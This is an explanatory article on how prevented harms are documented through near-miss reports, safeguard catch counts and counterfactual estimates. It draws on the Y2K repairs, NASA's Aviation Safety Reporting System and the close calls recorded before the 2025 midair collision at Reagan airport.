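# Documenting harms that were prevented: near-miss reports, records of what safeguards caught, and counterfactual estimates

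## What it takes to show that a harm was prevented

A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent harm, such as a rule, a vaccine, a filter or a monitor. When a safeguard works, the harm does not occur, and little evidence remains that it would have. Safety engineers, epidemiologists, regulators and, more recently, AI developers have tried to document prevention by collecting reports of near misses, publishing counts of what their safeguards stopped, and estimating how much harm would have followed without them. The work to repair the world's computers before the year 2000 shows why it is hard to make such records convincing.

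Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved storage space by writing years with two digits, so many systems still running in the 1990s would read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent heavily to find and correct the faulty code. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, gives an estimate of $100 billion for the United States alone, and estimates for the whole world run as high as $500 billion. After the date change, the committee found reports of hundreds of computer problems, including late Medicare payments and a degraded spy satellite system. Technicians fixed most of them quickly, and none caused serious disruption. The committee concluded that the spending had been necessary.

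Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, concluded the opposite, that most of the money was wasted, because countries that had done little fared about as well. Italy's official body for the problem did not meet until February 1999, and much of Eastern Europe ignored the matter. Even the Senate committee called the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising". Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who had led the consulting firm Deloitte's international work on the problem, defended the repairs in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017). He argued that other people's work had protected the countries that started late, because suppliers had already corrected their products and automated tools had cut the cost of repairing a line of code from a dollar or two to a few pennies. Italy had also done some work. By one estimate that Thomas cites, it spent about $97 per telephone line in 1999, compared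 with $195 in the United States and $38 in Venezuela. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) offered another explanation, that developing countries depended less on technology and were more used to coping when it broke. Quiggin accepts this explanation for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy.

### The preparedness paradox

In the NPR interview *'The Devil Never Sleeps' makes the case for disaster preparedness* (2022), Juliette Kayyem, a former US Department of Homeland Security official, gave the Year 2000 problem as the best example of the "preparedness paradox". The paradox is that the better people prepare, the less damage they see, and the more the preparation looks like an overreaction.

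Kayyem told NPR that the repair effort was successful because nothing happened on 1 January. That claims more than the evidence supports, because the day would also have been quiet if the threat had been small. Quiggin noticed that this ambiguity had protected the advocates of full repair from the start, since they could always credit a quiet New Year to their own programme. A manager who proposed to wait and fix things as they broke could save some money but risked being blamed for any failure. Quiggin later recalled in *Y2K* that every camp claimed victory when the day passed quietly.

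If voters reason in the way the paradox describes, politicians should gain little from prevention. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this using county records of the vote in the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, federal spending by programme, and the damage that natural disasters did to property and crops. They sorted the spending into relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost a crop, and preparedness, such as flood control works and hurricane planning. They then tested whether the president's party did better in a county after either kind of spending rose there. Their regressions controlled for disaster damage, the party's previous result in the county, lasting differences between counties, and national swings between elections.

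Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the party, or roughly $27,000 of relief for each extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. The federal government also spent far more on relief, an average of $3.05 billion a year between 1985 and 2004, compared with $195 million on preparedness.

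One possible reason Healy and Malhotra give, which closely matches the paradox, is that voters cannot observe what a disaster would have done without the preparation but can easily value a relief payment. None of their reported tests isolates this reason, and voters rewarded relief only when it reached individuals as direct payments, so a simple preference for receiving money may explain part of the result. They also suggest that governments may have overfunded airport security after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because this form of prevention was visible to everyone.

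Healy and Malhotra had to estimate damage that never happened to show that neglecting preparedness was costly. They compared the damage in each county with preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles, and found that 1% more spending went with about 0.105% less damage. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so a 1% increase in spending, or $6.7 million, went with about $49.4 million less damage. That gives an estimated $7.37 of damage avoided per dollar spent within a single election cycle. Levees and drainage works last longer than one cycle, and the total comes to about $15 per dollar with a 4% interest rate and 6% yearly depreciation.

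The 0.105 estimate has a standard error of 0.042, so the 95% range for the $7.37 one-cycle saving is roughly $1.60 to $13. The $7.37 is also an average over past projects. Healy and Malhotra expect the next dollar to save somewhat less, because governments tend to do the most urgent work first.

### The formula and its missing term

Every estimate of this sort rests on one subtraction:

**averted harm = expected harm without the safeguard − observed harm with the safeguard**

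Investigators can measure only the second term. The first is a counterfactual, what would have happened without the safeguard, so an analyst has to substitute a baseline, which is a specific no-safeguard scenario. The baseline might be last year's figures or those of a similar town that never adopted the safeguard. In Healy and Malhotra's study, it was in effect the damage their regression predicted a county would have suffered with less preparedness spending.

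The choice of baseline can matter more than anything else in the calculation. Suppose a hospital introduces a barcode check on drug doses, and the serious dosing errors it records fall from 120 in the year before to 20 in the year after. Over the same period, recorded errors fall from 120 to 30 at a neighbouring hospital of the same size that has no barcode check. Both hospitals had also adopted a clearer prescription form. The estimate is that the check averted 100 errors if the baseline is the hospital's own previous year, but only 10 if the baseline is the neighbouring hospital.

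| Baseline | Expected errors without the check | Observed errors | Averted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same hospital, previous year | 120 | 20 | 100 |
| Neighbouring hospital, same year | 30 | 20 | 10 |

Both baselines are defensible. Comparing the hospital with its own past keeps the patients and most of the staff the same, but any effect of the new form is counted as an effect of the barcode check. Comparing it with the neighbouring hospital removes the effect of the form, but the nurses there may be more careful. The smaller estimate is also more fragile, since it would have halved if the neighbouring hospital had recorded 25 errors instead of 30. Data from a third hospital, or from several earlier years at both, would reduce the uncertainty more than a more exact count of the 20 errors.

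The Year 2000 problem produced a far wider gap. The Senate committee reports that in late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2–3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and industrial controls, to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 pointed to 0.001%. Thomas cites a British government figure of around 7 billion embedded systems worldwide in 1996. At that number, the early forecast implies at least 140 million failures and the late one about 70,000. Estimates of averted harm based on the early forecast will therefore be about two thousand times larger than those based on the late one, even before considering what any repair achieved.

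The committee and Quiggin disagree partly because of this difference in dates. The committee defended the spending by citing what witnesses and researchers had told it in 1998 and early 1999, when the risk of doing nothing looked dire. That defense addresses whether the decision was reasonable at the time, but it does not establish how much harm the repairs averted, since a decision can be sensible even if the danger later proves small. Quiggin also disputes the decision itself, arguing that the evidence against full repair was clear by mid-1999.

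The figure for observed harm can also be too low if people do not report what went wrong, which makes the safeguard look more effective than it was. The committee noted that companies and countries had no incentive to publicise their Year 2000 failures, and 32 countries reported no incidents to the official international centre even though reliable news services had described incidents in those countries.

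### Attribution and substitution

Even with a sound baseline, an evaluator must still decide how much of a good outcome is due to one safeguard and how much to other causes. Thomas credits the repairs first, but also says that computer systems turned out to be less tightly connected than people had feared, and that consultants and suppliers with something to sell had exaggerated the threat. The Senate committee adds that many organisations had switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on standby over the New Year. A calculation that credits the code repairs with the whole difference between the baseline and the outcome therefore overstates their effect, because some of that difference was due to those staff and to the slack in the systems.

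Where the danger comes from people, substitution reduces the averted harm further. Substitution occurs when a blocked person reaches the same end by another tool or route. For example, a thief may try a second bank after the first refuses a transfer. If the first bank counts only thefts from its own accounts, it will record a harm as averted when the theft has moved to the second bank. The observed term in the formula therefore has to include losses at both banks.

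### Near misses, catches and estimates

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of a safeguard, a person's action or luck. An incident is an event in which a system failed or behaved wrongly and caused some harm or intrusion. Thomas quotes a case from the International Y2K Cooperation Center in which one software fault led to both. On 31 December 1996, the control software at an aluminium plant subtracted the number of days counted so far that year from 366. Because 1996 was a leap year, the answer was zero, and the program accepted only positive numbers. The plant shut down and its equipment was damaged, so this was an incident. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its staff heard of the shutdown in time to switch to manual control, so the event there was a near miss.

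The Tasmanian near miss is unusually persuasive because the other plant had already shown what the fault would do. Most near misses have no such comparison. At 4 a.m. on 1 January 2000, the systems that report runway visibility at British airfields shut down because their date didn't match their master computer's. The weather was fine and no one was flying. Thomas, who audited the air traffic service's preparations, says that aircraft were never at risk, though someone else could call it a near miss that ended well by luck. The label depends on a judgement about which other circumstances were likely, so near-miss reports also rely on a counterfactual. An incident can also be a near miss for something worse, and how much worse depends on the same judgement.

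Catches are cases that a safeguard stopped, such as a fault that a test exposed or a message that a filter blocked. They are easier to count than near misses but harder to interpret. In 1998 a Swedish nuclear utility set the clocks in its reactor's computers forward to 1 January 2000, and the computers shut the reactor down. The test revealed a real fault, but it also suggests that the fault would have stopped power generation rather than endangered safety, since engineers commonly design such systems to shut down when something goes wrong. A count of catches also needs a denominator, the total from which the cases come. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. About 83 of them used dates, and 4% of those, or roughly three, had a fault. Reporting this result as "three faults in controllers that matter for food safety" gives a very different impression from reporting it as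 "three faults in 832".

Counterfactual estimates, such as Healy and Malhotra's $15, are attempts to calculate directly what would have happened without the safeguard. They are the only method that gives an amount of harm averted, but they also rely most heavily on assumptions. The cases that follow show how these methods are used in aviation, nuclear power, vaccination, air pollution, counterterrorism, online platforms and AI.

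Four questions help separate strong claims from weak ones in near-miss reports, safeguard records and counterfactual estimates: what did someone observe, what did they infer from it, who could check it, and what finding would have shown the claim to be false?

The claim that the Year 2000 repairs prevented widespread serious failures rests partly on inference. People observed the spending, the thousands of faults that testers found, and a quiet New Year. They inferred that, without repairs, those faults would have surfaced in use at about the same time and done great damage. The companies that held the repair records could have checked much of this, but Quiggin found that no government had published a serious evaluation. Australia's account of an estimated A$12 billion in public and private spending consisted of a 17-page report and a press release.

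Quiggin has the stronger argument on the fourth question because he named a test that the claim could fail. The consultancy Gartner had predicted that 35% of Year 2000 failures would occur during 1999, as financial years rolled over and forward-looking systems began processing dates in 2000. About twice as many should then have followed in 2000. But there were no reported failures of critical systems in 1999, even though some of the organisations involved were poorly prepared. One reply is that patches made elsewhere protected the unprepared. This may well be true of common commercial software, but the reply would be stronger if someone had checked which systems in Italy or in small firms had received those patches.

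Quiggin's alternative, to repair the few critical systems and fix the rest when they fail, works only where somebody notices the failure. From January 2000, a pathology computer system used in nine British hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women. More than 150 of them received wrong results, and women at high risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome were told they needed no further tests. Nobody found the error until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of affected births. Cases like this make it very likely that repairs elsewhere averted some serious harm, but they don't show that averting it required $100 billion.

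## The Aviation Safety Reporting System

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects voluntary reports of near misses and hazards from pilots, air traffic controllers and others who work in or around US aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying, pays for the system, but NASA runs it. NASA removes the names, and the FAA agrees not to use the reports to punish honest mistakes. NASA has received over 2.3 million reports since 1976, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), and now usually receives more than 10,000 a month.

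### The near miss before Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, the captain of Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 diverted to Dulles airport, outside Washington, because of bad weather. A controller cleared the aircraft for its approach when it was 44 nautical miles away at 7,000 feet, but did not give a minimum altitude. The crew immediately began descending to 1,800 feet, which was safe only much closer to the airport. On the way down, the captain noticed a 3,400-foot minimum on the chart but decided it did not apply. The aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia about 25 miles from Dulles, killing all 92 people on board.

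The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found in its 1975 report that pilots and controllers understood "cleared for the approach" differently. The crew believed a controller would not clear them until they were free of obstacles, while the controller expected them to follow the altitudes on the chart. Half an hour before the crash, another airline's pilot had received a similar clearance, asked for the minimum altitude, and landed safely.

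About six weeks before the crash, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same clearance, descended to 1,800 feet too early, and missed the mountain. They discovered the mistake only when they reviewed the chart after landing. They reported it through an anonymous programme that United had started that January. United sent a notice to its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

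That missing system only partly explains why the near miss did not prevent the crash, though it is the usual explanation. The NTSB found that United had also contacted FAA staff in the Dulles tower and believed afterward that controllers would monitor future flights by radar when they had time. United then showed the chart to several of its pilots, who all read it correctly, and decided that it did not need to recommend any changes to the FAA. Linda Connell, who directed the ASRS until 2018, gives a different account in *Safety through confidentiality*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. She recalls that United told the FAA about the confusing language, and that the FAA said it did not know what to do with the information.

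The FAA also had older warnings. The US Air Force had questioned the FAA's approach procedures in 1967, and TWA itself wrote in July 1970 that the ambiguity could be disastrous. The FAA cautioned its controllers that December, then cancelled the notice six months later. Other pilots could have learned of the danger through a national reporting system, but such a system would not have forced the FAA to act on warnings it already had.

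United could easily treat the event as one crew's mistake, because the plane had landed safely and a group of its pilots could read the chart. Unlike the staff of the Tasmanian aluminium plant, the airline had no earlier accident to show how serious the mistake was.

### Why NASA receives the reports

The FAA opened its own reporting programme in spring 1975. It promised confidentiality and no punishment, according to NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996), but Connell recalls that it had received no reports after six months. Eisenbraun's legal history, *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980), cites testimony that reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over, which suggests that the FAA had received at least a few.

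Pilots had good reason not to report incidents to the FAA, which could fine them or suspend their licences. It had also broken a promise of immunity in an earlier scheme for reporting near collisions in the air, which ran from 1968 to 1971. The FAA withdrew immunity after about a year, the number of reports collapsed, and it abandoned the scheme. Eisenbraun adds that participants believed the FAA had manipulated or left out some of their data. The pilots' union told the FAA that a working system would need someone else to receive the reports.

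NASA had no power to punish pilots, and its Ames Research Center in California was already studying human error in flight. The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975, and the ASRS opened on 15 April 1976. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) records that the system received 1,464 reports in its first three months. Over 99% of the reporters gave their names, evidently trusting NASA to keep them secret.

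Changing who received the reports probably explains much of the increase, since the FAA had already promised not to punish reporters. But at about the same time, the FAA also agreed to keep the names of airlines and aircraft models out of the database, and in return the main aviation organisations agreed to recommend the system to their members.

### How NASA handles a report

Anyone, including flight attendants, mechanics, drone operators and passengers, can file a report on paper or online. The form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA first checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. It forwards reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the NTSB, and sends copies of both to the FAA. The reporter's name stays attached to all of these.

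Two expert analysts then read each report within three to five days to look for urgent hazards, according to *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* by Hooey (2021), who directed the system at the time. The analysts have at least ten years' experience in flying, air traffic control, maintenance or a similar job. NASA bars them from holding ongoing jobs with the FAA or the airlines.

An analyst may phone the reporter to clear up details. NASA then stamps the strip, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. The analysts delete anything else that could identify a person or company, which is why many airports appear in the public database as "ZZZ". They also combine accounts of the same event and code each one so researchers can search for it. The public database contains only some of the reports, about 7% at the time of Connell's interview.

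When a report reveals a hazard that someone could fix, NASA sends an alert to the FAA, an airport, a manufacturer or whoever else is responsible. It has issued more than 8,150 alerts. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and sent 36 alerts, about one for every 246 reports. NASA can't order anyone to act on an alert. It also publishes a monthly newsletter, *CALLBACK*, with lessons from the reports.

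### Limits of immunity

FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current protections. The FAA may not use a report, or information derived from it, in an enforcement case unless it concerns a crime or an accident. But the FAA may learn of the same mistake from another source, such as a controller who saw it on radar. It can then investigate and formally find that the pilot broke a rule. The pilot still avoids a fine or suspension if all of these conditions hold:

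- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The original terms were more generous because one report protected everyone involved in the event. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed ending the waiver of penalties. He said immunity had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the FAA completed 324. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have broken a rule.

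The system's defenders responded by citing a NASA check of about 3,300 FAA enquiries from 1978, which found a matching report in only 175 cases. Immunity therefore affected about 26% of cases by Bond's count and 5% by NASA's. The percentages differed largely because Bond included only cases that the FAA had completed or would have pursued against airline pilots, while NASA included every enquiry in its sample. The eventual compromise kept the waiver but limited it to the person who filed the report.

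### Hazards that reports helped to fix

One of the first alerts concerned a danger very similar to the one that destroyed Flight 514. On a moonless night in 1976, a controller at Las Vegas told a pilot he could descend to 3,500 feet, then gave him a new heading. The pilot saw obstruction lights ahead and asked three times for the minimum safe altitude before learning that it was 4,800 feet. This was the second such report from Las Vegas. In response, the FAA barred the tower from assigning altitudes below the safe minimum to aircraft flying by visual rules, and began to consider a national rule.

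In a later case, mirrors at a solar power plant in the California desert were sending blinding light into cockpits. The FAA had approved the plant. NASA issued an alert after pilots complained, and the reports also reached the California Energy Commission. The plant eventually repositioned its mirrors, and Connell says the complaints declined.

Both cases show that a hazard existed and that someone changed something in response. In the solar case, complaints also fell later, though pilots may stop reporting a hazard once they think everyone knows about it. Neither case shows that a crash would have happened without the change, although Flight 514 makes that more plausible for Las Vegas.

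Such cases could be unusual successes, so the outcomes of all the early alerts are more informative. Billings and colleagues counted 130 alerts in the first three months and 108 replies from the FAA and others by mid-August.

| Reply to the alert | Number |
|---|---:|
| Action completed | 20 |
| Action started or planned | 31 |
| Action already under way when the alert arrived | 19 |
| Still under investigation, or outside the FAA's powers | 11 |
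| No problem found, or information wrong or insufficient | 27 |

Work was already under way in 19 of the 70 cases that led to action, so at most 51 of the 108 replies describe changes that an alert could have prompted. The 19 cases give only limited support to Bond's 1979 claim that the FAA already knew about most of the problems that the ASRS identified. The FAA may have known of other hazards without working on them, but an alert could still have been useful in those cases.

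The table also depends heavily on the FAA's own judgement. When pilots reported landing on taxiways by mistake, the FAA had "taxiway only" painted on one in Pontiac, Michigan, but decided that Atlanta's markings were already good enough. Outsiders could not easily check such decisions because anonymity removes details that an investigator needs. After an alert about a near collision at Spokane, the FAA complained that it could not trace the event and asked for dates, times and altitudes. NASA had left out the dates and times to protect the people involved.

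### Interpreting the number of reports

The number of reports in a year depends on three quantities:

**reports = flights × events per flight × reports per event**

The FAA can count flights and NASA can count reports, but nobody counts all the events, so nobody knows what share of them people report. A rise in reports could therefore mean that events have become more common or that people are reporting more of them. Suppose crews make one million flights in each of two years, and reports of premature descents rise from 100 to 200. If crews reported one in ten such descents in both years, the number of descents doubled from 1,000 to 2,000. If they reported one in ten in the first year and one in five in the second, the number stayed at 1,000.

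Several changes during the history of the ASRS could have affected the number of reports without any change in danger per flight. After the 1979 compromise, a colleague's report no longer protected the rest of the crew, so each crew member had a reason to file. In 2020 the number of reports fell by 39%, from 107,879 to 65,656, which Hooey attributes to the drop in flying during the pandemic.

The mix of reporters has also changed. Controllers and their colleagues supplied 34% of reports in a 1976 sample, but controllers supplied 3% in February 2026. Controllers have a separate safety programme with its own protections, so they have less reason to write to NASA, and the drop is poor evidence that they now see fewer hazards.

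The reports may also be inaccurate. The FAA says that nobody investigates them unless they lead to an alert, and that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder data. It advises against using the database to determine how common different events are or whether they are increasing. NASA's *ASRS*, a paper recommending the system to other industries, also acknowledges that voluntary reports are not a representative sample.

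### Did the system make flying safer?

NASA wrote in 1996 that the system had "without any doubt" saved lives. On the system's fiftieth anniversary, NASA called the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". These statements are compatible, since one can be confident that a system has prevented some accidents without knowing how many. But accident rates alone can't support even the claim that it prevented some, because many other things changed over the same years.

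The strongest rival explanation is the ground proximity warning system, which alerts pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. The FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328* credits this device and its successor with helping to cut the rate of such crashes from one in three million flights to less than one in 20 million. The FAA required airlines to install the device by December 1975, four months before the ASRS opened. After the crash of Flight 514, the FAA also changed its clearance rules and gave controllers automatic altitude warnings, and approach charts became clearer. Comparing accident rates before and after 1976 can't separate the effects of these measures.

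The same difficulty affects longer comparisons. In a June 2025 article, AOPA contrasts the 1970s, when the United States had an air disaster every year or so, with a recent run of 15 years without a major crash. It credits ground warnings and better communication between pilots and controllers. That run ended with the 2025 collision at Washington's Reagan airport. Officials had records of many earlier close calls there.

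Some specific claims for the ASRS are also doubtful. AOPA credits it with helping to show that controllers should state an altitude when they clear an aircraft for an approach. But the Flight Safety Foundation says the FAA had ordered new requirements for these clearances before the NTSB published its report on Flight 514, and therefore before NASA received the first ASRS report. The ASRS may have helped refine the change. One of its early alerts described continuing confusion about altitude restrictions, and the FAA sent controllers a further notice.

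A better test would compare countries that introduced ground warnings at about the same time but started confidential reporting in different years. If the ASRS model has a large effect of its own, accidents should fall further in the countries that adopted it earlier. Even this test might miss a real effect, because major crashes are rare and foreign airlines can learn from NASA's public database.

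The system's defenders reply that it is meant to find hazards and does not need to measure them. Charles Billings, one of its designers, wrote that its usefulness lay in careful study of the narratives, "not in quantitative knowledge one can gain from counting adverse events". This is a good answer to the complaint about denominators. Hooey describes a report that an arrival chart showed 2,000 feet instead of 3,000. The publisher could confirm the error and correct the chart without knowing how many crews had noticed it. Incidents also have an advantage over accidents as a source of such information because, as NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* points out, they happen more often and the crews survive to explain them.

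The defenders' reply is weaker when the FAA has to choose between hazards. If it can afford to fix only one of two airports, it needs to know which is more dangerous, and the airport with more reports may just have pilots who are more willing to file them. A lack of reports is not evidence of safety either. The reply therefore justifies running the system, but not claims about how many accidents the system has prevented.

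### Conditions that made reporting work

Railways, hospitals and fire services have adopted versions of the system, and several proposals would create one for AI. The evidence is strongest for two of the conditions behind its success, because reporting failed without them. Reporters need protection from punishment, as the collapse of the 1968–71 scheme showed. They also need a recipient they trust, and in 1975 they did not trust the FAA.

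Other features probably helped, although there is no similar failure to show that each was necessary:

- A federal regulation, and not only a promise, prevents the FAA from using the reports against pilots.
- NASA has kept its word. The FAA stated in 2021 that there had been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.
- Unions, airlines and other users have advised NASA on the system since the beginning, and they encouraged their members to take part.
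- Analysts know the work well enough to recognise a hazard in an ordinary account of a flight.
- NASA can send warnings to the whole industry, and organisations with the power to fix a hazard usually reply.
- Reporters can see from the alerts and newsletters that someone has read and used their accounts.
- The FAA pays for the work. Connell said in 2018 that funding had been flat since 1997, even though the number of reports kept growing.

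Programmes run by a single company can meet some of these conditions, and many airlines now have one. But NASA warns that a company may suppress information that makes it look bad or helps a competitor. Lessons also stay inside the company unless it shares them, and United's 1974 notice was not shared with other airlines.

The ASRS also benefits from the fact that airlines compete for passengers but use the same airports, controllers and approach procedures. If a crew nearly hits a mountain on the way into Dulles, every other airline that lands there can use what the crew learned.

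## The close calls recorded before the 2025 collision at Washington's Reagan airport

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an airliner and a US Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. In 1974, United's warning about the approach to Dulles had stayed within the airline. By 2025, the United States had at least ten systems for recording close calls or measuring how near aircraft came to each other, and several contained evidence of the danger at Reagan.

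### How the aircraft came to meet

The airliner, American Airlines flight 5342, operated by PSA Airlines, was due to land on the airport's main runway. A controller asked its crew to switch to runway 33, which is shorter and which planes reach by crossing the river from the southeast. Controllers often made this request to make room for departures. The helicopter was flying south on Route 4, a path along the river's east bank with a maximum altitude of 200 feet.

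NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report on the accident, calculates that a helicopter at 200 feet over the east bank would pass about 75 feet below a plane on the normal descent to runway 33. The gap would be smaller farther out over the water. The Army crew's altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low, and the aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

The FAA relied on pilots to prevent such collisions through "visual separation", in which a pilot who reports seeing another aircraft becomes responsible for avoiding it. The army crew told the controller twice that they had the airliner in sight. The NTSB concluded that the instructor pilot had probably seen the lights of a different plane.

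### Counting the close calls

The NTSB announced its first figures in March 2025. Michigan Public (2025) reported that between October 2021 and December 2024, Reagan had 944,179 commercial takeoffs and landings and 15,214 "close-proximity events" between airliners and helicopters. In 85 of these events, the aircraft came much closer. The final report gives the same numbers and adds a third count.

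| Horizontal distance | Vertical distance | Events | Events per month | Share of operations |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Under 1 nautical mile (6,076 feet) | Under 400 feet | 15,214 | 390 | 1 in 62 |
| Under 600 feet | Under 400 feet | 210 | 5.4 | 1 in 4,500 |
| Under 1,500 feet | Under 200 feet | 85 | 2.2 | 1 in 11,100 |

An event counted only if it met both limits. The 15,214 events include the 210 and the 85, and those two groups may overlap. The final report lists the 85 as 0.004% of operations, but its own counts give 0.009%.

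Flying's *NTSB Urges ‘Immediate Action’ at D.C. Airport Following Fatal Midair* called all of the roughly 15,000 events near misses, which is too strong. The FAA defines a near midair collision as one in which aircraft come within 500 feet of each other or a crew member reports a collision hazard, but two aircraft could be almost a mile apart and still be among the 15,214. The counts come from radar, which does not show whether a helicopter pilot had seen the plane and was steering around it. Many of the events were probably routine passes under visual separation. But the fatal encounter also began as such a pass, which is safe only if the pilot is watching the right plane.

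The events seem rarer when measured against airliner operations, at one in 62, than against helicopter flights, since most airliners never met a helicopter. The FAA's flight-tracking data show 13,866 helicopter flights on the routes near the airport in the 13 months before the collision, or about 1,070 a month. At 390 events a month, that is roughly 37 events per 100 helicopter flights. The comparison is rough because the two periods differ and one flight can produce several events, but it suggests that helicopter crews routinely met airliners at these distances.

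### Who held which records

Pilots and controllers reported far fewer close calls than radar detected. One reason is that a crew may not notice a helicopter passing below, or may not consider it a danger.

| Record | Period | Close calls between planes and helicopters near Reagan | Who had access |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | Feb 2020–Oct 2024 | 85 | The pilot's airline, ASIAS |
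| Controllers' voluntary reports | Jan 2011–Aug 2023 | 26 | FAA air traffic staff, ASIAS |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | Mar 2013–Mar 2024 | 90 | FAA air traffic staff, ASIAS |
| NASA's public ASRS database | 1988–2024 | 33 | Anyone |
| Army near-miss reports | Oct 2019–Feb 2025 | 0 | The Army |

ASIAS (Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing) is an FAA programme that pools anonymised data from airlines and other operators. The 85 pilot reports and the 85 closest passes on radar are different sets of events. The ASRS total excludes the many reports that NASA does not publish.

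The Army did not take part in ASIAS or request the FAA's data. Military flights made up 79% of the helicopter traffic on the routes near Reagan, yet the Army had no near-miss reports from the area. Its pilots could file them but rarely did. The Army also had no programme for analysing its helicopters' flight data, because nobody had funded one. Such a programme could have shown that 49% of helicopter flights on the stretch of Route 4 near the collision exceeded the altitude limit at least once.

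PSA Airlines reviewed its own pilots' reports and the pooled data but had no access to the radar measurements. Neither PSA nor the pilots' and controllers' unions identified a heightened risk of collision with helicopters at Reagan.

The FAA's air traffic organisation had access to most of the data. One of its programs automatically flagged 874 risky encounters around Reagan between June 2022 and May 2025. But FAA staff mainly checked each one for rule violations, and they classified none as a near midair collision. Aircraft under visual separation could pass close to each other without breaking any rule, so this kind of review would miss that danger.

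The FAA also had no process for telling helicopter operators when their aircraft had set off a collision alarm in an airliner. One operator that learned of its role in such events changed its procedures. There was no standard definition of a close encounter. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Price (2026) told the NTSB's board that early and later estimates of the number of events conflicted.

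One available measure made Reagan look safer than average, but it left out the altitudes at which planes crossed Route 4. It counted how often an onboard system ordered airliner crews to climb or descend because another aircraft was dangerously close. Crews near Reagan received 13.9 of these orders per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally, and the airport ranked 114th of 257. The system does not give these orders to a descending plane below 900 feet, where they would often be false alarms.

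The pattern is easier to see in hindsight. The 90 mandatory reports of close calls with helicopters were among 172,518 reports about the airport's airspace, and after the collision the NTSB knew which 90 to look for. The NTSB also gives no figures for other airports to compare with Reagan's 15,214, so we can't conclude from that number alone that Reagan was unusually dangerous.

### Warnings from the control tower

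Some of the airport's own controllers had identified the danger years before the collision, so it was not apparent only in hindsight. In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the area where the 2025 accident later happened. Controllers formed a working group and proposed moving Route 4 east, over a highway and away from the approach to runway 33. Members of the group told the NTSB that they proposed it again in later years. One recalled hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of security or "continuity of government operations". The NTSB could not obtain any documents recording the requests or the replies.

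In 2022 the group used the FAA's automatically flagged encounters to choose three "hotspots" to mark on the helicopter chart. One was where the aircraft collided in 2025. The FAA's charting office rejected the hotspots because its specifications reserved them for hazards on the ground.

FAA rules also required an annual review of each helicopter chart, but the FAA could not produce any record of these reviews for the Washington chart. A reviewer could have found the 75-foot gap by comparing the helicopter route with the approach path, without any data on close calls.

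The first cause the NTSB listed was that the FAA had placed the helicopter route too close to the approach path, had not regularly reviewed routes and data, and had not acted on recommendations. Other causes included the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the airliner, the tower's workload and the Army's failure to make its pilots aware of altimeter errors. At the NTSB's hearing, FAA officials acknowledged that the air traffic organisation had missed the signs of risk.

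Moving the route would very probably have prevented this collision, because the helicopter would not have been crossing the path to runway 33. Marking the hotspots on the chart would have been less likely to prevent it. The marking might have made the army crew more careful, but the crew already believed they could see the airliner.

### Why a near miss can make people feel safer

The same near miss can be evidence that a system is dangerous or that its safeguards work. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) tested which interpretation people tend to choose. In one study, students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager who had a near miss about as highly as the one who succeeded, and higher than the one who failed.

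In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups data about failures and gave only one group an additional paragraph about near misses. In their experiments, people with near-miss information made riskier choices. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

A run of safe outcomes is weak evidence of safety when disasters are rare, though it justifies some extra confidence. Suppose each of the 85 closest passes at Reagan over 39 months had an independent 1% chance of ending in a collision. With about 26 such passes a year, the airport could expect a collision roughly every four years, but the chance of all 85 ending safely would still be 0.99<sup>85</sup>, or about 43%.

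People's responses to a near miss also depend on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) studied choices about hurricanes, cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. People who interpreted a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took fewer precautions than those who interpreted it as a disaster that almost happened.

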